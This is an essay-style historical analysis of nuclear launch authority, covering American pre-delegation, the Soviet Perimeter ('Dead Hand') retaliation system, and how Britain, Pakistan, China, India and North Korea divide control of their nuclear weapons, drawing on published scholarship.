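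Feaver and Geers conclude that permissive action links (PALs) must not be able to obstruct a commander who has been granted launch authority in advance. The commander must therefore already have the unlocking codes, so the PALs do not restrain him.

Locks are still useful under pre-delegation. A code held at a general's headquarters still stops a thief, an allied pilot or a crew acting on its own. Locks can protect against everyone below the level to which the president has delegated authority, so the choice of level matters a great deal. The locks would still restrain thousands of people if seven generals held the codes, but very few if every major with a dozen aircraft needed to act alone.

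Advance authority hardly conflicted with locks in 1959, when there were almost no locks. Kennedy created the conflict in 1962, when he ordered locks for the weapons in Europe but left the European commander's advance authority in place. He could have reconciled the two by letting that commander hold the unlock codes or, as Wiesner had proposed, by releasing them in a crisis.

Before 1977, SAC had no such difficulty with its Minuteman missiles, because its commander could have used his emergency authority without waiting for a code from anyone.

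### Whether the instructions restrained anyone

The National Security Archive offers a more favourable reading. When it published some of the papers in the late 1990s, it accepted that presidents had allowed almost automatic use against incoming bombers. But it argued that in other cases they wanted to prevent impulsive use, and that they authorised pre-delegation partly to reduce the danger of an all-out nuclear exchange. Berlin seemed one of the most likely places for a war between the superpowers to start, and the instructions barred a commander in Europe from responding to an attack on his troops by striking the Soviet Union.

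This is a convincing account of what Eisenhower intended. The torpedoed carrier, the *Panay* and the rule about minor attacks all fit it. So does the behaviour of the generals before they had written limits. In 1957 LeMay told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they left the ground. The 1959 instructions did not allow him or his successor to do that, so they took authority away from a general who already thought he could start a nuclear war on his own judgement.

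The instructions might not have worked. The rule against striking the Soviet Union was useful only if the Soviet Union also kept a war in Europe limited, and the Archive acknowledges that Soviet leaders had publicly rejected the idea. The Archive also wondered whether the detailed instructions had gaps. The 1968 minutes, which it obtained in 2012, revealed a very large one. For at least four years, orders meant to help presidents avoid a nuclear catastrophe could have led to an attack on a country that had done nothing.

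The restraint also depended on the character of a few men. Burr writes that Eisenhower was very confident that his commanders would not exceed their instructions. One of them was Thomas Power, LeMay's successor at SAC, whose stability worried his colleague General Wade. Eisenhower could dismiss a general he distrusted, but only if he learned of the problem in time.

### After 1968

The record is thin after Johnson left office. He passed the Furtherance papers to Henry Kissinger, Richard Nixon's national security adviser, but Burr found nothing to show whether Nixon changed the policy. Ellsberg had heard that Nixon renewed it with modifications.

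In 1976 the government reportedly planned to revoke some or all of the advance authority. Bruce Blair's research indicates that pre-delegation continued until at least the late 1980s. Both accounts could be true if the government withdrew only part of the authority, or restored it later. The Minuteman code of 1977 does not appear to have been part of this change, since SAC introduced it to reduce the number of crews it needed.

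The problem remained. In 1978 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, concluded that a president caught in Washington could either command the forces until he was killed or try to escape, but not both. From the Carter years onward, the government developed elaborate plans to keep a legal successor alive. These plans may have replaced pre-delegation or may exist alongside it.

The public does not know whether any American commander has such authority today. In 2001 the Defense Department apparently resisted the full release of Eisenhower's instructions because some of the text related to war plans still in effect. This is weak evidence that delegation continues, since those passages could concern targets or procedures unrelated to it. Secrecy keeps an enemy from learning details that would help defeat the arrangements, and it leaves an enemy who plans to kill the president unsure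 whether someone else can order a launch.

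## Perimeter: the Soviet system for retaliating after the leadership is cut off

American presidents prepared for decapitation by giving a few generals written permission to act, while the Soviet Union relied more on equipment. Perimeter, which it put on combat duty in 1985, is a network of sensors, radio stations and rockets that can send launch orders to nuclear missiles after an attack has killed the leaders or cut them off. The leadership has to switch it on in a crisis, and according to most accounts, a few officers in a bunker then make the final decision. People often call the whole system Dead Hand, but that name best fits a fully automatic version that the Soviet Union considered and almost certainly never used.

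### Tight control without locks

Soviet leaders at first controlled nuclear weapons by keeping them away from the soldiers who would fire them. Pavel Podvig's *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) explains that the weapons industry, not the armed forces, stored, assembled and delivered the first bombs. In 1958 a separate directorate of the defence ministry took over. Early missiles stood on duty without warheads, and bombers did not carry nuclear weapons on patrol. Before anyone could use a weapon, the directorate's staff had to take it out of storage, move it into place and attach it to a missile or load it onto an aircraft.

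This made coded locks less urgent, and the Soviet Union introduced them much later than the United States did. But the arrangement had gaps, since ships' crews took custody of their nuclear weapons when they sailed. From the second half of the 1960s, the crews of silo-based missiles also had custody of fully armed weapons, because missiles meant to fire quickly needed their warheads already fitted. Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, who later headed the General Staff, the military's central command, thought that both superpowers had essentially solved the control of tactical nuclear weapons only by the late 1970s. His interview appears in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study for the Pentagon that records the recollections of Soviet officers and weapons designers.

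### Cuba in 1962

The gaps mattered most during the Cuban missile crisis. The Soviet Union sent nearly a hundred tactical nuclear warheads to Cuba, along with missiles that could reach American cities. General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the operation, said in 1992 that Khrushchev had allowed the commander there, General Issa Pliyev, to use short-range Luna rockets against an American invasion if he could not reach Moscow. In September 1962 the General Staff drafted an order granting the same permission, but the defence minister, Rodion Malinovsky, never signed it. When the crisis began, Moscow told Pliyev not to use any nuclear weapons, and repeated the ban on 27 October.

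If Gribkov was right, Pliyev had much the same conditional authority as Eisenhower's generals until Moscow withdrew it, just when he might have used it. Kennedy, by contrast, left the American instructions in force. But Moscow's ban was only an order, and the warheads had no coded locks to enforce it.

Four Soviet submarines also sailed towards Cuba, each with one nuclear torpedo. On 27 October American destroyers dropped practice depth charges on one of them, B-59, to make it surface. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, later said that the captain, who had no contact with Moscow, ordered his crew to prepare the nuclear torpedo, and that other officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, calmed him down. Other Soviet submariners have doubted the story, and accounts differ on what the captains' orders allowed. Whichever account is right, the crew had custody of the torpedo and needed no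 code from Moscow to fire it.

### Why Soviet leaders feared decapitation

In the late 1960s a high-level commission settled a dispute between missile designers by recommending that the Soviet Union absorb a nuclear attack and then fire whatever survived. Podvig writes that at about the same time the government considered launch on warning and rejected it. The designers of the new command system required an unauthorised launch to be about as unlikely as a catastrophic asteroid collision.

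The strategy did not require many missiles to survive. According to one Soviet document that Podvig cites, the military expected to lose about 85% of its mobile launchers and still destroy 80 targets in the United States with the rest. But someone had to be alive to give the order, and the order had to reach the surviving launchers. This problem was worse for the Soviet Union than for the United States because the Soviets depended more on land-based missiles. Burr and Savranskaya (2009), in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, note that these missiles were cheaper to make and that Soviet geography made submarines difficult to deploy.

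David Hoffman, a Washington Post journalist who wrote *The Dead Hand*, emphasises two American decisions. In a 2009 interview with Daily Kos, he said that President Carter's 1980 nuclear directive, PD-59, made the Soviet leadership a target, and that Pentagon officials leaked this part so that Moscow would know. Then NATO prepared to put Pershing II missiles in West Germany, which the Kremlin feared could reach Moscow in six to ten minutes. The United States gave the missile a range that fell short of Moscow, but Soviet officials did not rely on that. In the summer of 1983, the commission overseeing Soviet military industry held about twenty meetings on the Pershings and none on Reagan's plan for missile defence in space.

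These events explain why the Soviet Union hurried to finish Perimeter, but not why it began the project. Beudot's *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand*, which draws on Hoffman's book, dates the start of development to 1974, six years before PD-59. General Varfolomei Korobushin, who had been responsible for the Strategic Rocket Forces' control systems, told Hines and colleagues that American airborne command posts, in development since the early 1970s, had worried the Soviet military. He said that by 1977 the Soviet military had developed "a similar but better system" for ordering launches.

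Soviet leaders may also have wanted to avoid deciding whether to launch. At an exercise in 1972, officers told Leonid Brezhnev that an American first strike would kill 80 million Soviet citizens. A general who was there recalled that Brezhnev trembled when he had to press a button for a practice launch, and asked the defence minister whether it was definitely an exercise. As Hoffman describes it, Perimeter let a leader who had six minutes to respond to a warning pass the decision to someone else.

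### From activation to launch

In peacetime the Soviet command system physically could not carry out a launch order until the leadership sent what Podvig calls a preliminary command. The duty officer at the General Staff would first set up a conference call, probably with the Soviet leader, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff, over a secure network called Kavkaz. If they agreed, they would send the command from portable terminals called Cheget, the Soviet equivalent of the American nuclear football. Podvig considers it almost certain that the Soviet leader, unlike an American president, could not order a launch alone.

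The preliminary command opened the channels through which a launch order could travel and authorised at least one reserve command post to issue that order if certain conditions were met, but it did not itself launch anything. Blair's first public account of the system, *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993), describes this step as a "fail deadly" message from the General Staff to a radio station near Moscow. The message contained part of the unlocking codes without which lower commanders could not fire.

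Sensors then monitored Soviet soil for signs of nuclear explosions. Korobushin listed light, radioactivity and a sudden rise in air pressure, and other officials added ground shaking. Using several kinds of sensor protects against some errors, since an earthquake shakes the ground but produces no flash or radiation.

The system also had to establish that the leadership and the General Staff's central command post were gone. In Blair's account, electronic devices detected the break in communications. As long as the General Staff was in contact, the decision stayed with the leaders, who could choose not to retaliate.

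If all the conditions were met, authority passed to a duty crew. Hoffman describes three or four officers in a concrete globe deep underground near Moscow, who used a checklist to confirm that the leadership had switched the system on, that contact had been lost and that there was evidence of nuclear strikes. Beudot puts the globe in the Urals, perhaps confusing it with Grot, a separate command post inside a mountain there. In an obituary essay for Colonel Valery Yarynich in West Hawaii Today (2012), Hoffman writes that Yarynich, a communications specialist who later worked on Perimeter, spent ten days inside that mountain in November 1983 proving that a radio signal could get out.

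The crew's order went out through a buried low-frequency antenna to command rockets as far as 600 miles away, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. According to Korobushin, the command rockets' silos could withstand more than twice the blast pressure that ordinary Soviet missile silos were guaranteed to survive. During a flight of about thirty minutes, the rockets passed over the missile fields and broadcast launch orders, and the missiles below launched without any action by their own crews.

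That last feature removed an important safeguard. In the mid-1970s a technical fault sent about thirty command centres of the Strategic Rocket Forces an order to go on combat alert. Podvig, citing Yarynich, reports that only one obeyed and the others recognised the order as a mistake. The same scepticism could have stopped a genuine order. Beudot writes that in exercises many officers who received a launch order tried to call headquarters to confirm it. Perimeter solved this problem for the "always" side of the dilemma by sending the order straight to the missiles, but once the crew in the globe had acted, nobody further down the chain of command could refuse.

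### The test of November 1984

On 13 November 1984, American intelligence tracked two Soviet long-range missiles fired forty minutes apart. The launches looked like an ordinary test, but Blair later learned from people who had designed and operated Perimeter that they were a rehearsal of the system's whole chain.

The General Staff, working from a simulated war room in Leningrad, activated the radio station near Moscow. The station sent a launch order to a command rocket, a converted SS-20, at the Kapustin Yar test site in southern Russia. The rocket flew to within radio range of Kazakhstan and relayed the order to an SS-18, the largest Soviet missile, which flew from its silo to a test area in Kamchatka.

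The test showed that an order could travel from the radio station to a missile through a rocket in flight. It did not show how the order would originate in a war, because the General Staff was present and had started the exercise. Yarynich was still working on faults in the system that year, and the system entered service the next year.

### Whether a human makes the last decision

Blair's 1993 article gives the crew the smallest role. He writes that a small team has to be present "to carry out certain mechanical procedures" and that everything else is automatic. In his description, the apparatus forms the launch order. Hoffman describes the same few people as a "human firewall" whom the system empowers to launch. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009), based on research by the journalist Nicholas Thompson, also says that Perimeter was not totally automatic.

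The best-known Western accounts of Perimeter all depend heavily on Yarynich, who joined the project in its last year of development. He gave Blair key details in the early 1990s, and Hoffman and Thompson both interviewed him at length. Podvig cites his 2003 book for much of the procedure. Blair had other sources, including American officials who confirmed parts of the story.

Blair and Hoffman may also be describing the same facts. An officer who presses a button when three lights come on is following a mechanical procedure, but he can also refuse. Yarynich believed some officers would refuse. Beudot cites Hoffman's book, in which Yarynich calls the crew a "last layer of sanity", since there might be little point in retaliating if half the world was already destroyed. Hoffman himself thought a well-drilled crew "would naturally push the button".

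The false alert of the 1970s supports Yarynich a little, because it shows Soviet officers doubting an order that looked genuine. However, those officers were serving in peacetime and could check with their superiors. The crew in the globe would know that nuclear weapons had exploded on their country and that nobody was answering. They might be able to refuse but have no information suggesting they should. Podvig says that the degree of autonomy the operators would have is unknown, and the evidence probably doesn't support a firmer conclusion.

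### The automatic version that officers refused

The interviews by Hines and his colleagues are more independent of Yarynich, but they contradict one another. In December 1992 Korobushin told Hines that Russia had a working system called Dead Hand, which would launch all the remaining missiles even if every leader and command centre had been destroyed, with "no need for anyone to push a button". When Hines asked whether an earthquake could set it off, Korobushin said it was switched off and the leadership would activate it only in a crisis.

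Nine months later Hines interviewed Viktor Surikov, a senior missile engineer, who said that he and his staff had designed the automatic trigger. According to the interview summary in Hines and colleagues, Surikov's institute director and Oleg Baklanov, the party official responsible for military industry, both approved it. Akhromeev then rejected it on the advice of Korobushin, a general he trusted. Surikov said the trigger "was never realized".

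Surikov's version is more convincing. He named the people on both sides of the decision, and he was admitting that his own design had failed. Korobushin was answering a question about PD-59 and wanted to show an American that attacking the Soviet leadership would have been futile. He may also have confused the command rockets, which existed, with the trigger that he had helped to stop. In the same interview, he misremembered which marshal commanded Soviet forces in Cuba. The summaries of both interviews were written from notes, so some of the confusion may not be his.

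Burr and Savranskaya report that several other interviewees believed the Soviet Union had deployed the automatic trigger for use in crises. But General Andrian Danilevich, a senior planner on the General Staff, said the Soviet Union had explored such systems, "considered them too dangerous and unreliable and halted their development".

A document from 1985, the year Perimeter went on duty, largely settles whether the system was fully automatic. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the Central Committee's department for military industry, complained that a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system had not received enough attention. He would hardly have said this if such a system were already in service. Podvig (2006), who published the passage in *Dr. Strangelove meets reality*, concludes that the command system has never operated in an automatic mode. The document does not rule out a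 later change, but it is better evidence than anyone's recollections.

Supporters of automation wanted to remove from the process the officer who might refuse. According to a Kirkus review of Hoffman's book, Soviet commanders worried that human operators "might have pangs of conscience". Opponents worried about error, a concern Danilevich stated most clearly. Hoffman agrees that the Soviet leadership thought it too risky to trust computers with the decision. Nobody recorded what Korobushin told Akhromeev.

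The known supporters of an automatic trigger were a missile engineer and party officials in charge of weapons production, while senior officers stopped it. This is evidence against the view that the military always favoured "always" over "never". It also fits a complaint repeated in the interviews that Soviet industry pushed weapons on the armed forces that they had not asked for. The officers' motives may not have been purely about safety, since an automatic trigger would also have taken a decision away from them.

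The officers also had an alternative to automation, because command rockets, several reserve command posts and an underground crew already made retaliation much more likely. Automation would have protected only against a crew that survived and then refused to act, so Akhromeev could reject it without making retaliation much less likely.

### Whether Perimeter made leaders more patient

Perimeter's defenders claim it made nuclear war less likely, because a leader who is sure of retaliation doesn't have to launch on a doubtful warning. Yarynich made this argument to Thompson, and The Dish's *The Soviet Doomsday Machine* (2009) quotes Thompson's conclusion that the Soviets "also built the system to deter themselves".

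A calculation with invented numbers shows when the argument works. Suppose a leader thinks he has a 95% chance of retaliating against a real attack if he launches at once, but only 30% if he waits. He considers a mistaken launch as bad as failing to answer a real attack. If p is the probability that the warning is real, launching at once raises the chance that he answers a real attack by 0.65 × p, but carries a 1 − p chance of a mistaken launch. He should launch if p is above 1/1.65, or about 61%. If Perimeter raises the chance of retaliation after waiting to 90%, the gain from launching at once falls to 0.05 × p, so he should wait unless p is above 1/1.05, or about 95%.

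In the earlier example of a sensor with one false alarm a year, the chance that an alarm meant a real attack was one in 2,800 on an ordinary day and 78% in a crisis.

| | Launch if the chance of a real attack is above | Alarm on an ordinary day | Alarm in a crisis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Perimeter | 61% | Wait | Launch |
| With Perimeter | 95% | Wait | Wait |

In this example, Perimeter prevents a launch that would have had a 22% chance of being a terrible mistake. The leader should wait after the crisis alarm whenever he believes that a delayed reply has at least a 67% chance of success. Submarines that can still receive orders could give him that confidence too. If he doesn't trust Perimeter enough, and thinks it raises the chance only from 30% to 50%, he should still launch.

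There is only weak historical evidence that Perimeter made leaders more willing to wait. The Soviet government had already chosen in the late 1960s to absorb an attack before retaliating. Soviet leaders did not respond to the false alarm that Stanislav Petrov handled in September 1983, but Perimeter was not yet in service. Russia did have it in January 1995, when a radar detected a Norwegian research rocket. President Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his Cheget terminal. Podvig doubts this, partly because there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the terminal to Yeltsin only after the event. If they did, the incident reveals little about how a Russian leader behaves under pressure.

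Some of the interviews contradict the idea that Soviet leaders planned to wait. Korobushin said he mainly wanted a system that could launch as soon as it detected American launches. Radar would confirm an attack about 14 minutes before the first impact, and Moscow could send a decision to every launch site in 13 seconds, which left the leadership more than ten minutes to think. Surikov said well-informed leaders didn't believe their forces could absorb an attack and respond effectively, and that they preferred to strike first if war seemed certain. Podvig says that after the Soviet Union began preparing in the early 1980s to launch during an attack, the procedure still relied on detecting nuclear explosions before a launch order. These accounts may differ partly because some describe what the equipment could do and others describe what the plans called for.

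Perimeter also creates risks. Podvig notes that because activating it is less drastic than launching missiles, the threshold for a preliminary command was "not prohibitively high". A leader might therefore activate it in a crisis where he would never have ordered an attack. From then on, the country would depend on the sensors, the communications check and the crew.

A false radar alarm would not pass those checks, because it produces no explosions. But a single nuclear explosion in Moscow might, because it could both trigger the sensors and destroy the General Staff's command post. The two conditions are therefore not independent. Soviet leaders might have assumed that a single explosion was an accident and decided not to retaliate, but in this case they would be dead. A good reason for having a crew is that someone would still have to judge whether the explosion was an accident.

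### Why the Soviet Union kept it secret

A guarantee of retaliation deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, the Soviet Union builds a doomsday machine and delays announcing it, with disastrous results. The real Soviet Union never announced Perimeter, and Yarynich told Hoffman that the secrecy was "utter stupidity". The public learned of the system from Blair two years after the country collapsed.

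At least one Soviet official, Belyakov, had seen the problem. His proposal for an automatic system included notifying the adversary when the leadership switched it on.

Hoffman says he has no proof of why the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, but he suspects that officials feared the United States would find the system and target it. Thompson heard the same explanation. It is somewhat plausible, because Perimeter depended on a small number of radio stations, bunkers and rocket silos. But the government could have announced that the system existed without revealing where it was.

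Thompson's other explanation for the secrecy is that the system could calm Soviet leaders without foreigners knowing about it. That may be true, but publicity would not have made the system less calming, so this explains why secrecy was acceptable but not why anyone wanted it. Habit probably mattered too. Podvig points out that the Soviet Union never tried to explain any of its command procedures to the United States, even those that emphasised waiting for confirmation. He also doubts that an explanation would have worked, since Americans were very sceptical of Moscow's 1982 promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

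Secrecy would have been most dangerous in a crisis. American planners who did not know about the command rockets might have thought that killing the Soviet leadership would prevent retaliation, which would have given them more reason to try it.

### The American command rockets

The United States had command rockets before the Soviet Union did. In the 1960s the Air Force introduced the Emergency Rocket Communications System, which replaced the warheads on a few Minuteman missiles in Missouri with radio transmitters. If ordinary links failed, officers could record a launch order, load it into the transmitter and fire the missile, which would broadcast the order from space. The Air Force retired the system in 1991.

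The two systems had the same purpose, but the American rocket broadcast to people, while the Soviet rocket broadcast to the missiles. The people receiving the American order, mainly bomber and missile crews, had to check that it was genuine and then carry it out themselves. The United States could also launch Minuteman missiles by radio from an aircraft if the underground crews were dead, but that too required officers on board. The American rocket system had no sensors to confirm an attack and no procedure for handing over authority. It was a way for an officer who already had the right to order a launch to transmit that order.

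For that reason the rockets alone were not the American equivalent of Perimeter. Blair argued that the closest counterpart was pre-delegation, which relied less on machinery and gave more people the authority to launch. Eisenhower's generals always had that authority and judged for themselves whether the conditions for using it were met. The crew in the globe received theirs only after the leadership had activated the system, and sensors checked some of the conditions for them. On paper the Soviet arrangement was stricter, although an American general would have had far more information and experience than a few duty officers.

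### Perimeter today

Russia inherited Perimeter and has apparently kept it. Blair wrote in 1993 that the Russians were spending lavishly to keep it on combat alert at all times. His account is compatible with Korobushin's statement that it was switched off, because crews can staff and maintain a system that the leadership has not activated. In 2011 Sergei Karakayev, the commander of the Strategic Rocket Forces, confirmed that Perimeter existed and was on duty.

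Viktor Yesin, a retired general and former chief of staff of the rocket forces, said in 2018 that Russia had modernised Perimeter. Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* translates the Interfax news agency's report of the interview. Yesin also warned that Russia might abandon retaliation for a doctrine of striking first if the United States put missiles in Europe again. He evidently doubted that Russia could safely wait to retaliate, even with Perimeter.

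In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president and the deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, brought up the "dead hand" in an online quarrel with Donald Trump. Trump responded by announcing that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. Medvedev used the system as a public threat, which the Soviet government had never done, but he gave no information about its condition.

Russia's official doctrine has become more explicit about launching before an attack lands. Since 2020 Russia has reserved the right to use nuclear weapons if it receives reliable data that ballistic missiles are heading for it or its allies, and a 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant to keep an attacker guessing. Russia's radars still give it little time to decide, and he expects the basic procedure remains the Soviet one, in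 which a launch order normally comes only after explosions on the ground.

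## How other nuclear states have divided launch control

The United States and the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads and enormous sums to spend on commanding them. Other nuclear states have had smaller forces that an enemy could destroy more easily, and some have also faced a much stronger neighbour or the danger of a coup. Some of these states still kept tight control for decades while their ability to retaliate was in doubt. Fear of losing the chance to retaliate therefore does not always lead governments to give up control, even where that fear should be strongest.

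### Three types of control

The political scientist Giles David Arceneaux has studied eight of these states: Britain, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan, North Korea and South Africa, which dismantled its six weapons around 1990. He calls a state delegative if its leaders hand down the ability to use nuclear weapons in peacetime, conditional if they do so early in a crisis, and assertive if they do so late in one. To classify a state, he looks at how far its procedures centralise decisions, whether its warheads are kept on missiles or stored separately, and whether locks restrain the people who hold the weapons.

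Under delegative control, military units hold complete weapons with few or no locks. Under conditional control, leaders keep warheads off the missiles until a crisis begins, and military units can bypass any locks. Under assertive control, leaders store the weapons' parts separately, often add coded locks, and may not give the military the weapons until after a nuclear attack on the country.

Conditional control is most dangerous during the handover, when an enemy may mistake a precaution for preparations to attack. Narang adds that the officers who receive the weapons may have little practice with them and would be making decisions under the stress of war.

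### Why leaders delegate

Feaver made the first predictions about new nuclear states in 1992, in *Command and Control in Emerging Nuclear Nations*. Reliable data were scarce, so he reasoned from general principles. He expected civilians to delegate control of the weapons if they trusted their officers, and leaders to keep control themselves if they feared a coup. He also expected more delegation in states with a nuclear-armed enemy and a small arsenal that might be destroyed before it could be used.

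Arceneaux (2015) tested these ideas on India and Pakistan in *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations* and found the reverse of Feaver's first prediction. Indian civilians kept the warheads away from an army that had never attempted a coup, while Pakistan, whose army had repeatedly seized power, had the looser system. Pakistan's army largely decided for itself how much control it would have, whereas Feaver had assumed that civilians make that decision.

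This result depends partly on whether one looks at peacetime or a crisis. In 2015 Arceneaux classed Pakistan as delegative, but he later moved it to his conditional category because it keeps tight control of its weapons in peacetime. Feaver would expect roughly that of a country prone to coups, though India is still evidence against his theory.

Narang links the timing of delegation to how a state plans to use its weapons. A state that plans to use them first against an invading army has to delegate early, before the invaders overrun the weapons or cut communications with them. A state that plans only to retaliate against a nuclear attack can wait. States with what he calls a catalytic strategy fall in between. They threaten to reveal or test a weapon so that a friendly power will intervene. South Africa planned to do this to draw in the United States, and might never have given its armed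 forces a usable weapon.

In his later theory, Arceneaux asks first whether a state has a nearby enemy with much stronger conventional forces, then whether the regime faces threats from within. If it faces neither danger, how the state divides launch control depends on how much independence its armed forces have.

| | Regime secure at home | Regime threatened at home |
|---|---|---|
| **Much stronger conventional enemy nearby** | Delegative: France in the Cold War | Conditional: Pakistan, and probably North Korea |
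| **No such enemy** | Delegative if the military is independent (Britain), assertive if it is not (India, China) | Assertive: South Africa |

Arceneaux reports that his theory correctly predicts seven of eight cases. He leaves out North Korea for lack of evidence, and he seems to count France twice, because his theory gives different reasons for its delegation before and after 1991. Counted by country, the theory is right in six of seven. The exception is Israel, where the theory predicts delegation because the military is independent, but civilians appear to keep custody of the weapons.

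The score is less impressive than it sounds, because he knew most of the outcomes when he built the theory and studied only India, Pakistan and South Africa in depth. His explanation has also changed. In 2015 he thought relations between civilians and the military mattered most and outside threats explained little, but by 2019 he considered the conventional threat most important. He has since written a chapter on the subject with Feaver. According to a review of the chapter (NDU Press, 2024), they think regional powers delegate according to their own circumstances and do not follow the Cold War pattern.

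### Britain's unlocked submarines

All of Britain's nuclear weapons are on submarines, and at least one is always at sea with armed missiles. Only the prime minister may authorise their use, but the crew can physically launch without a code from outside. The United States offered Britain permissive action links (PALs), and Arceneaux notes that Britain declined them because it trusted the professionalism of its armed forces. The Ministry of Defence argued in 2007 that such locks are "not relevant" on submarines because so many people have to act together to launch. The American navy relied on much the same argument until the 1990s.

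Each new prime minister writes a "letter of last resort", which is kept in a safe aboard each submarine. It tells the captain what to do if he cannot reach any political leader. According to a Swedish defence study that Arceneaux cites, the captain's four options are to place himself under American command, sail to Australia if it still exists, destroy the capital of the country that attacked, or use his own judgement.

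Only the last of these options leaves the decision to the captain. A prime minister who chooses one of the others makes the decision in advance, and can decide against retaliation. The letters therefore differ from Eisenhower's instructions, which set out when a commander could use nuclear weapons. The letters also don't physically restrain the crew, who could launch without opening the safe.

In *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, Arceneaux (2021) attributes Britain's choice to a long tradition in which politicians set the goals and the armed forces plan how to meet them. The Royal Air Force already had this freedom in the 1950s and 1960s, when it held every part of Britain's bombs. Its pilots were supposed to wait for a coded order before attacking, but no electronic lock enforced the rule. Fear of invasion does not explain Britain's choice very well, because a Soviet army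 would have had to defeat NATO's forces on the continent and then cross the English Channel.

British submarines may lack an outside launch code as much because of how submarines operate as because of military tradition. A submarine has to leave port with its warheads already on its missiles, and it may lose contact with commanders on shore. French captains also appear able to launch without political approval. But the United States eventually added an outside code to its submarines, so Britain could probably have done the same.

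### Pakistan's battlefield weapons

Pakistan has a long border with India, whose conventional forces are much stronger. Pakistan's leaders have openly relied on nuclear weapons to make up the difference. In 2009 a Foreign Office spokesman warned that a widening gap in conventional arms would "lower the nuclear threshold". Pakistan later began to deploy Nasr, a short-range nuclear missile for the battlefield. Khalid Kidwai, the retired general who had run the nuclear programme's secretariat, said in 2015 that some Indians had been looking for room to fight a limited conventional war, and that Nasr removed that room.

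A battlefield missile deters an invasion only if someone can fire it before Indian troops reach it. Narang expects Pakistan to attach warheads to the Nasr missiles and move them out when India mobilises. After that, few physical restraints may stop the crews from firing, even if they still need an order. He suggests Pakistan might then have "not one 'redline' but ten", one for every brigadier with a Nasr battery who has lost contact and must judge whether the country is about to fall.

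In peacetime, Pakistan has strong reasons to keep control of its nuclear weapons. The armed forces have taken over the government four times since 1947, and the country faces terrorism and religious extremism. The army has dominated the nuclear programme since a coup in 1977. When Benazir Bhutto became prime minister in 1988, she had to agree not to change nuclear policy. Pakistan stores warheads apart from missiles and screens everyone in the programme every two years, checking their finances, political links and mental health.

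Pakistan refused American PALs because it feared that the United States would hide something in them to disable Pakistani weapons. It has since developed its own version, but Arceneaux reports that Pakistan's forces may be able to bypass it in a crisis. If so, the locks mainly protect against thieves and rogue insiders in peacetime and would do little to restrain a battery commander in a war.

No public document shows that Pakistan would delegate launch authority early. Feroz Khan, a retired Pakistani brigadier, has suggested that the battlefield force must be able to fire if it loses contact, but much of the remaining case for early delegation is inferred from Nasr's purpose. Narang acknowledges that Pakistan might keep Nasr batteries in secure places until late in a war. That would preserve control but make Nasr less useful against a sudden attack.

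### China and India: warheads stored apart

China tested its first nuclear weapon in 1964, and for decades it had only a few missiles, which took a long time to prepare for launch. *Survivability in the New Era of Counterforce*, a chapter by the political scientist Christopher Clary, concludes that China arguably had no truly survivable weapon until it fielded a mobile solid-fuel missile in the late 2000s. If a vulnerable arsenal were enough to make leaders delegate launch authority, China's leaders would have done so.

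China kept its warheads in a central depot and a few regional stores, away from the missile units. A political commissar oversaw the stored warheads and released them only on orders from the party leadership. China promised not to use nuclear weapons first, and its forces practised attaching and launching warheads after a simulated nuclear attack. The system had to work after such an attack, but retaliation did not have to be quick.

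China could accept this risk partly because no enemy seemed able to conquer it. Even the Soviet Union was badly supplied in the Far East, where Chinese troops often outnumbered Soviet troops by more than two to one. Chinese leaders also had political reasons for tight control, since Mao feared that rivals who got hold of the weapons would undermine him. Arceneaux does not think the turmoil of the Cultural Revolution threatened the regime. That judgment is debatable, but his theory predicts assertive control either way.

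India reached a similar arrangement by a different route. It has had no attempted coup since independence in 1947, but its politicians have kept the armed forces out of many decisions. Civilian agencies held the nuclear components while the military held the missiles and aircraft. Arming a weapon also required two codes from the political authority, entered at the same time. India accepted this arrangement even though its early command system was vulnerable and it had a nuclear-armed neighbour on each side. Clary doubts that India had a reliable, survivable way to reach China's eastern cities even several decades after its first nuclear test.

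By 2026 it was no longer safe to assume that either China or India kept all its warheads separate from its missiles. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute reported in 2024 that China was believed, for the first time, to have some warheads on high alert, and the Pentagon has reported that China is preparing to adopt a launch-on-warning posture. In 2025 the institute cited India's submarine patrols and its new missiles in sealed canisters as signs that India might be moving towards keeping some weapons assembled in peacetime.

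Leaders can keep control of warheads that are mounted on missiles. Coded locks can replace some of the protection that separate storage provided, as they did in the United States. China probably has such locks, but little is known about them. Launch on warning could help Chinese leaders avoid delegating launch authority, though it would increase the risk from false alarms.

Submarines make India's existing system of control harder to maintain. Narang thinks India might keep control of its land-based missiles until late in a war but give a submarine's crew the ability to launch as soon as the submarine sails. He also lists India among the states that might delegate early in a crisis, because it could be tempted to strike Pakistan's long-range weapons before Pakistan used them. Arceneaux, however, classes India as firmly assertive.

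### North Korea's promise of automatic retaliation

In September 2022 North Korea adopted a law that gives Kim Jong Un "all decisive powers" over nuclear weapons. Under the same law, an attack that endangers the command system will trigger a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", according to a plan decided in advance. Kim thereby promises that the weapons will be used even if he is dead.

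American and South Korean forces could defeat Kim's army and might try to kill him at the start of a war, so he has reason to want a launch to be possible even then. He also has to worry about rivals at home, which is a reason to keep the weapons from his own officers in peacetime. North Korea has mobile missiles, but the force is small and its communications may be poor. Narang mentions rumours that the country once relied on the mobile phone network, which an enemy would probably jam at once.

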